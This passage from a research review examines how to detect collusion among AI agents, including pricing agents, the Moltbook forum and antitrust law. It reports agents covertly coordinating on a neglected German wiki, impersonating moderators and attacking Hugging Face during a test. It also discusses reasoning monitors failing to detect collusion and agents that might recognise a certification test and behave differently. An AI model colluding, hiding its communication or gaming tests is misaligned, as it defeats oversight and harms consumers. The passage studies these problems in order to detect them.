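The experiment does not establish the third claim, that agents wrote entries for others to read. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote down their half of the problem in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Abrahamsson and colleagues interpret this as agents keeping their own notes. However, the agents could not tell which kind of store they had, so an agent writing for others would also have written in both.

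The prompt included an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, cross-agent reads by GPT-6 Astra fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both systems. The agents looked at the store once, while it was still empty, and did not look again after their partner wrote to it. They also wrote down their own results less often.

The models with low rates could use shared results. When the researchers put the partner's half in the store beforehand, all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, found it and nearly always answered correctly. In the main experiment, these models had usually left nothing for a partner to find. So an observer who saw no coordination would have learned little about what the same agents might do once somebody else filled the store.

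Some cross-agent reads were accidents. In one run, two agents working on unrelated number sequences both saved their result as "eighth_term". One of them opened the entry, found the other's 77, dismissed it as wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. In an earlier version of the replication with different wording, GPT-5 nano had cross-agent reads in 17 of 50 runs. Excluding entries that the reader had earlier written under the same name left only 2 runs.

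The software around a model can also hide coordination. In that earlier version, all 50 of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs were invalid because it often wrote a sentence before its command, and the program rejected those replies. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs in the main replication because it put several commands in one reply. Neither result shows whether the models would use each other's work.

*Colosseum* also relies on a known task, but it studies agents that form a coalition and pursue a secondary goal to their team's detriment. It treats the team's work as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent makes its own choices and the team's score depends on how those choices fit together. An auditor who knows the scoring rule can calculate the best possible score and compare it with what the team achieved. For example, the best delivery schedule might score 100, but the team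 scores 80 because two agents save the most convenient slots for each other. The auditor can measure the loss of 20 without seeing the models' internal states. Poor planning could cause the same loss, so the auditor also has to check whether the suspected coalition gained from it.

### Roles and repeated phrases on Moltbook

In public records, the agents' task is rarely known. Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses a Moltbook archive covering January 28 to February 20, 2026, with 90,704 active agents and 2.73 million interactions.

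Yee and Koh first grouped the agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions. One group of barely active agents contained 93.5% of the population, and another 4.9% were active contributors. The groups were well separated, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Yee and Koh note that the large inactive group inflates this figure. We would also expect a few busy members and many quiet ones on a forum where nobody coordinates.

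Next, they looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents. They treated the earliest post as the source and later ones as adoptions. This produced 10,323 chains and about 8.6 million adoptions, more than three for every interaction in the archive. Many of these are probably ordinary expressions, since a shared two-word phrase was enough to count. Agents built on the same model may also choose the same words without reading each other's posts, and the archive does not record which model each agent used.

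In two analyses of how phrases spread, Yee and Koh found opposite relationships between exposure and adoption. In the first, the chance that an agent uses a phrase rises from about 0.8% with no earlier exposures to 9% after ten. In the second, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They interpret both results as signs that repeated exposure loses its effect. Neither analysis shows that exposure caused adoption, because agents interested in a topic will see and use its vocabulary more often. Comparing exposed agents with similar agents that had not seen the phrase would be a better test.

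Cooperation on technical problems was rare. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Yee and Koh scored them on the presence of code and tests, whether the code had valid syntax, and the quality of the comments. The 164 threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below comparable threads with a single agent, and only 6.7% met the standard for success. The problems that attract several agents may be harder, as Yee and Koh acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether the code solved the problem.

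People can tell their agents what to post, which makes the record harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that comments arrive too quickly for people to be behind all of them, but that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. An observer looking for coordination is likely to pick out those posts. One person could also give many agents the same instruction, which would look like an idea spreading among them. Yee and Koh's measures do not separate human instructions from agents' own behaviour.

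### A message board on a neglected wiki

Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues inferred joint activity among AI agents from public records in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on September 4, 2026. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that had been given a web-lookup task and were using public websites to communicate. They describe the agents as colluding, meaning that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage on the task in a way their developers did not intend.

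Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the roughly 17,000 new ones were clearly unusual even without a statistical test. Moltbook has no similar quiet period to use as a baseline.

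The content of the posts is the main evidence that the agents were acting together. Copies of one model working on the same task might each find the same obscure wiki without knowing about the others, but that would not explain why they shared answers and coordinated live.

As Abrahamsson and colleagues put it, an edit history shows what agents wrote but not what they read. A reply is good evidence that its author read the earlier post, but an answer with no replies may have helped many other agents or none. To measure the wiki's effect on the agents' results, an investigator would need their answers to the original task, and preferably answers from agents without access to the wiki for comparison.

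The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the researchers' main evidence of who ran the agents was the names of some accounts, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and server logs that pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports that 98.5% of DseWiki edits came from Azure addresses.

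Neither clue is conclusive. Anyone can choose a name that mentions OpenAI, and collusion.wiki reports that the agents also impersonated the site's moderators. Azure has many other customers. Together the clues are stronger, because a prankster would have needed both the names and a large operation on the same cloud service.

The number of names does not show how many agents there were either. The posts carried about 3,700 names, roughly five posts per name, but one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they counted bidders on Ethereum.

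The day after the report appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE. The company promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour. Its acknowledgement settled the question of attribution, but not whether the agents intended to collude. noze cautions that the logs cannot show whether they did, and adds that anyone trying to contain such agents has to deal with the behaviour either way.

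Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered. Attribution may be harder there if no company comes forward. People can also copy the names and posts from DseWiki now that they are public, so a matching name on a new site is weaker evidence than it was before the report.

Investigators had far more evidence from another incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents used an internal file-sharing service as a message board during a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Von Arx and her colleagues believe these were probably different agents from the ones on the wiki. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Unlike a public edit history, such transcripts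 can show whether an agent read a message before acting on it. But they were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

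## From a statistical signal to a claim of collusion

The agents on the German wiki left messages that anyone could read. In a market, an investigator usually has only a statistic, such as the correlation between two firms' bids, and must decide whether it justifies an accusation. Whether it does depends on how many innocent firms would produce the same statistic and on what the law prohibits.

### How false alarms add up

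Suppose 40 firms bid in a market and an investigator tests all 780 pairs of firms for suspicious correlation. Two of the pairs are colluding, and the test catches both. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 39 of the 778 innocent pairs, so about 95% of the flagged pairs are innocent.

The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{colluding}\mid\text{flagged})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{flagged})} = \frac{P(\text{colluding})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{\text{power}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

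In the example, the odds that a flagged pair is colluding are 2/778 × 1/0.05, or about 1 to 19. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio that Harrington uses to judge proposed bans. Its value here, 20, is too small to make up for the rarity of colluding pairs.

The investigator could require a stronger correlation. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which keeps the chance of flagging even one innocent pair below 5%. For the Fisher statistic described earlier, this raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 4.0, and the investigator needs about three times as many rounds to keep the same power. The correction assumes that innocent firms' bids are independent, but those of innocent Ethereum builders are not, so a longer record would not clear the innocent pairs.

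A different kind of evidence can help much more. Suppose the investigator also checks whether both firms in a flagged pair keep passing up profit, and then whether the pattern stops when an investigation becomes public. Suppose too that each check catches 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The table shows the average number of pairs still under suspicion.

| Evidence | Innocent pairs | Colluding pairs | Share of suspected pairs that are colluding |
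|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| Correlation and missed profit | 1.9 | 1.6 | 45% |
| Correlation, missed profit and a change after the investigation | 0.1 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Correlation and a check with the same innocent cause | 19 | 1.6 | 8% |

The middle rows assume that an innocent pair that fails one check is no more likely than any other innocent pair to fail the next. The last row drops this assumption. Two builders who receive the same private transactions may raise their bids together and submit them at similar times. If half of the innocent pairs with correlated bids also have similar timings, checking the timings adds very little evidence.

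The most useful additional evidence often comes from outside the bidding record. Builders that legally belong to one company can fail every test of behaviour, but an investigator can clear them by checking an ownership register. Bajari and Ye consulted industry experts about profit margins for a similar purpose. An investigator also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If high prices were the reason for examining a market, they are not new evidence against the firms in it.

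### Reading the agents' reasoning

The stated reasoning of language models could supply a different kind of evidence. Lee and Park checked this reasoning against behaviour by running copies of the same model against each other for 300 rounds. They tested nine models with two sellers and eight of those models with three sellers. In half of the instructions they asked only for long-run profit, and in the other half they added that a lower price might attract customers.

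In the two-seller market, Lee and Park used another language model to list the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as that the competitor's price affected the agent's own sales. They looked for the same links in the recorded prices, sales and profits. Their main method was Granger causality, which tests whether adding the past values of one series improves a forecast of a second series based on the second's own past. With three sellers, they compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the links between the sellers' prices. A match of 1 means the reasoning and the record contain the same links.

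| Model | Δ, two sellers | Match, two sellers | Δ, three sellers | Match, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | −0.68 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
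| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | −0.59 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 described its own behaviour most accurately in both markets and still earned more than the competitive profit, so a model that describes its behaviour accurately does not necessarily set competitive prices.

The two-seller values of Δ are probably too high. Lee and Park put profit per seller at 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under joint pricing, but the correct figures for this market are 0.223 and 0.337. Under one set of instructions they report a Δ of 1.04 for Sonnet, although the index cannot exceed 1. If they used the incorrect benchmarks throughout, the corrected values are about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku, while Mistral falls slightly below the competitive level. The three-seller benchmarks are sound.

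Lee and Park found no significant relation between accuracy and collusion, but their sample was too small to rule one out. With nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and theirs was −0.30. The match also depends on how much prices move. In the three-seller run they plot, Sonnet settled near the joint-profit price within 20 rounds and stayed there. A flat price record contains almost no information about who was watching whom, so Sonnet's low match may not mean that its reasoning was false.

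The paper's title says that monitoring such reasoning "cannot detect collusion", which goes too far. Accurate reasoning should make collusion easier to spot. Lee and Park separately compared the agents' stated intentions with their pricing and found that the two Claude models wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. They acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from that text alone.

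*Position* (2026), a conference paper by Matthew Riemer and others, tests more directly whether a reader can recognise collusion. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the two-seller market and altered its internal states to make it compete more or less fiercely. Average Δ ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. A copy of the model then read the agents' reasoning and estimated how likely they were to be colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% regardless of how the agents priced. They repeated the test with seven models and two scoring methods, and none of the models could track the change in behaviour.

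This result supports Lee and Park's practical conclusion, but altering the model may itself have caused its written reasoning to stop reflecting its pricing. When the researchers instead told agents to collude, the agents' reasoning changed noticeably. Written reasoning can therefore strengthen a case for collusion if it describes coordination, but is poor evidence of innocence if it doesn't.

The model's internal states may reveal more. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses these states on simulated auctions. It ranked a colluding exchange above an innocent one 99% of the time when both agents used the same model and 85% when they used different ones. But the researchers had planted the coordination themselves, and outsiders do not have access to the internal states the detector needs.

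### Agreement in American law

In the United States, sellers may generally charge high prices and watch each other, as long as they have not agreed to do so. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, requires an agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, explains that similar prices are not enough to prove one because each firm may have arrived at its price independently. Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence must also point to "plus factors", which include a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

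Statistical evidence can contribute to a claim of collusion. A price record can show parallel conduct, and an audit that finds a year of missed profit suggests that a seller was acting against its own interest. But a seller that fears a price war also passes up profit, and this evidence would be the same whether or not the sellers had agreed.

Cornish-Adebiyi concerns casino hotels in Atlantic City that used pricing software from Cendyn. Hotel guests allege that room revenue rose by about 22% between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell by 8%. Casino hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to bring in gamblers, so the guests argue that hotels acting independently would have cut their prices. They also allege that each hotel continuously supplied private data on its prices and occupancy, knowing that competitors would benefit, and accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. A Cendyn executive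 allegedly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

A lower court dismissed the hotel guests' case because it saw no agreement between the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. At this stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask only whether they make an agreement plausible, so the guests still have to prove their case. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim proceed. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026.

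A criminal conviction requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt, as a Justice Department official stressed in September when discussing the hotel case. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports his remarks, along with a traditional bid-rigging case. In August, a jury convicted an Oklahoma erosion-control company and two of its staff, after four other people had pleaded guilty in the same investigation. Prosecutors encourage such cooperation by offering leniency to companies that report a cartel. If two pricing programs have learned by themselves to keep prices high, as in Harrington's example of the booksellers, nobody at either company has an agreement to confess.

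### The RealPage cases

The lawsuits over rental software also rest mainly on evidence other than rents. The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains a proposed settlement with one of them, Willow Bridge, describes two main allegations. The first is that landlords gave RealPage daily, non-public data about their leases for use in pricing competitors' apartments. The second is that, by adopting the software, landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing. Neither allegation depends on calculating how much the software raised rents, as Calder-Wang and Kim did.

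A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025, *Competitive Impact Statement*). RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government pursue the property managers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requires RealPage End Sharing Competitively Sensitive Information*).

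Nine states are still suing RealPage, and a court recently refused to dismiss their case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (October 2, 2026). One of the landlords, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' non-public data. A separate class action by renters against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court has approved (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the March 29, 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's own case. None of these steps resolved whether the landlords had agreed on rents.

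The Willow Bridge settlement would mostly regulate data. The company could not use pricing software that draws on competitors' non-public information, or share its own non-public information with them. It would have to let the government inspect the code of its own pricing software. If it bought software from another company, it would have to get a certificate from the vendor or accept a monitor.

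These terms give the government much more information than prices alone, and they address the conduct it complained about. But they would do little about agents that need no private data from competitors. Fish and colleagues' language models received none, so a ban on sharing such data would not have affected them.

### Collective dominance in Europe

European law has a route that does not require an agreement. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty on competition prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and several companies can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, confirm that this "collective dominance" can arise from tacit coordination alone. An authority has to consider four points:

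- whether the companies can easily reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
- whether each can see if the others are keeping to it
- whether a credible deterrent makes undercutting unattractive
- whether competitors or customers could undermine the arrangement

The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but expects that algorithms may lead to more cases. It notes that software from a platform or another outside supplier can help even dissimilar companies coordinate, and that AI can make competitors' behaviour easier to monitor.

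An authority doesn't have to show that any company threatened or punished another, as long as a credible deterrent exists. This helps because a successful threat leaves no trace in the price record. But the authority still needs to know what would happen after a price cut. In the experiments by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, programs could usually have earned more by departing from their high prices, so the deterrent often wouldn't have made price cuts unprofitable. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, one seller ignores its rival and so provides no deterrent.

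A dominant position is lawful in itself, so an authority that proves collective dominance must also show abuse, although it need not show intent. The guidelines cover abuse that shuts out competitors. Their principles on dominance also apply to cases about excessive prices, but they do not explain how to decide when a price is excessive, which an authority would have to do to challenge two agents for charging 1.70.

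### Proposed rules

Several proposals would let authorities act without proving that people agreed to collude. One would ban pricing programs that fail Hartline and colleagues' audit for missed profit, regardless of what anyone intended. But such a ban would also catch honest firms that keep their prices steady, unless they experimented with prices they did not want to charge.

Courts could instead judge the effects of each program case by case. American courts already weigh harms against benefits for most restraints of trade, but only after finding an agreement. This approach suits software that does both good and harm, such as the rental programs, which seem to have helped landlords cut rents in the 2009 recession. *Position* objects that high prices and stable market shares often have causes unrelated to collusion. A court that cannot identify the cause will let some colluding firms go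 and punish some innocent ones. Conduct tests can narrow the explanations, but they depend on a model of demand that the two sides' experts will dispute.

A more drastic change would be to treat tacit collusion between algorithms as an agreement. *Position* comes close to this when it argues that regulators should presume an intention to collude when firms use reasoning agents, and require those firms to show that their agents compete. It reasons that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. California has moved slightly in this direction with a law that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

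But a firm may have no way of knowing how to comply with the rule. Neither bookseller in Harrington's example knew about the other's program. A court could hardly order them to ignore prices that every customer can see, and a seller that responds to its rival's prices may just be competing. The rule would be fairer if it named particular conduct, such as feeding competitors' private data into a pricing program, but then it would again fail to cover agents that use only public prices.

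*Position* also proposes that AI agents be required to pass a behavioural test before they may make market decisions. Examiners would keep the test private and change it often, so developers could not train their agents to pass it. They would measure actual prices and profits instead of reading the agents' reasoning. An agent would have to price close to the competitive benchmark, since a low Δ alone does not rule out very high prices. Examiners would test it against copies of itself and a range of competitive and collusive rivals. Each certificate would apply to one set of instructions, and changing them would void it.

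The experiments with instructions support that last condition. When the researchers told the DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, but the sellers earned less, with Δ falling from 0.44 to 0.19. Keppo and colleagues had found that a similar instruction cut GPT-5-mini's price almost to cost, so examiners cannot assume that an instruction will have the same effect on different models.

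A certificate is useful only if agents behave in the market as they did in the test. *Position* concedes that an agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, with no sign of this in its outputs or reasoning, and compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Even an agent that behaves consistently may later meet rivals that the examiners did not include. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers captured more of the monopoly profit when paired with each other than either model did against itself.
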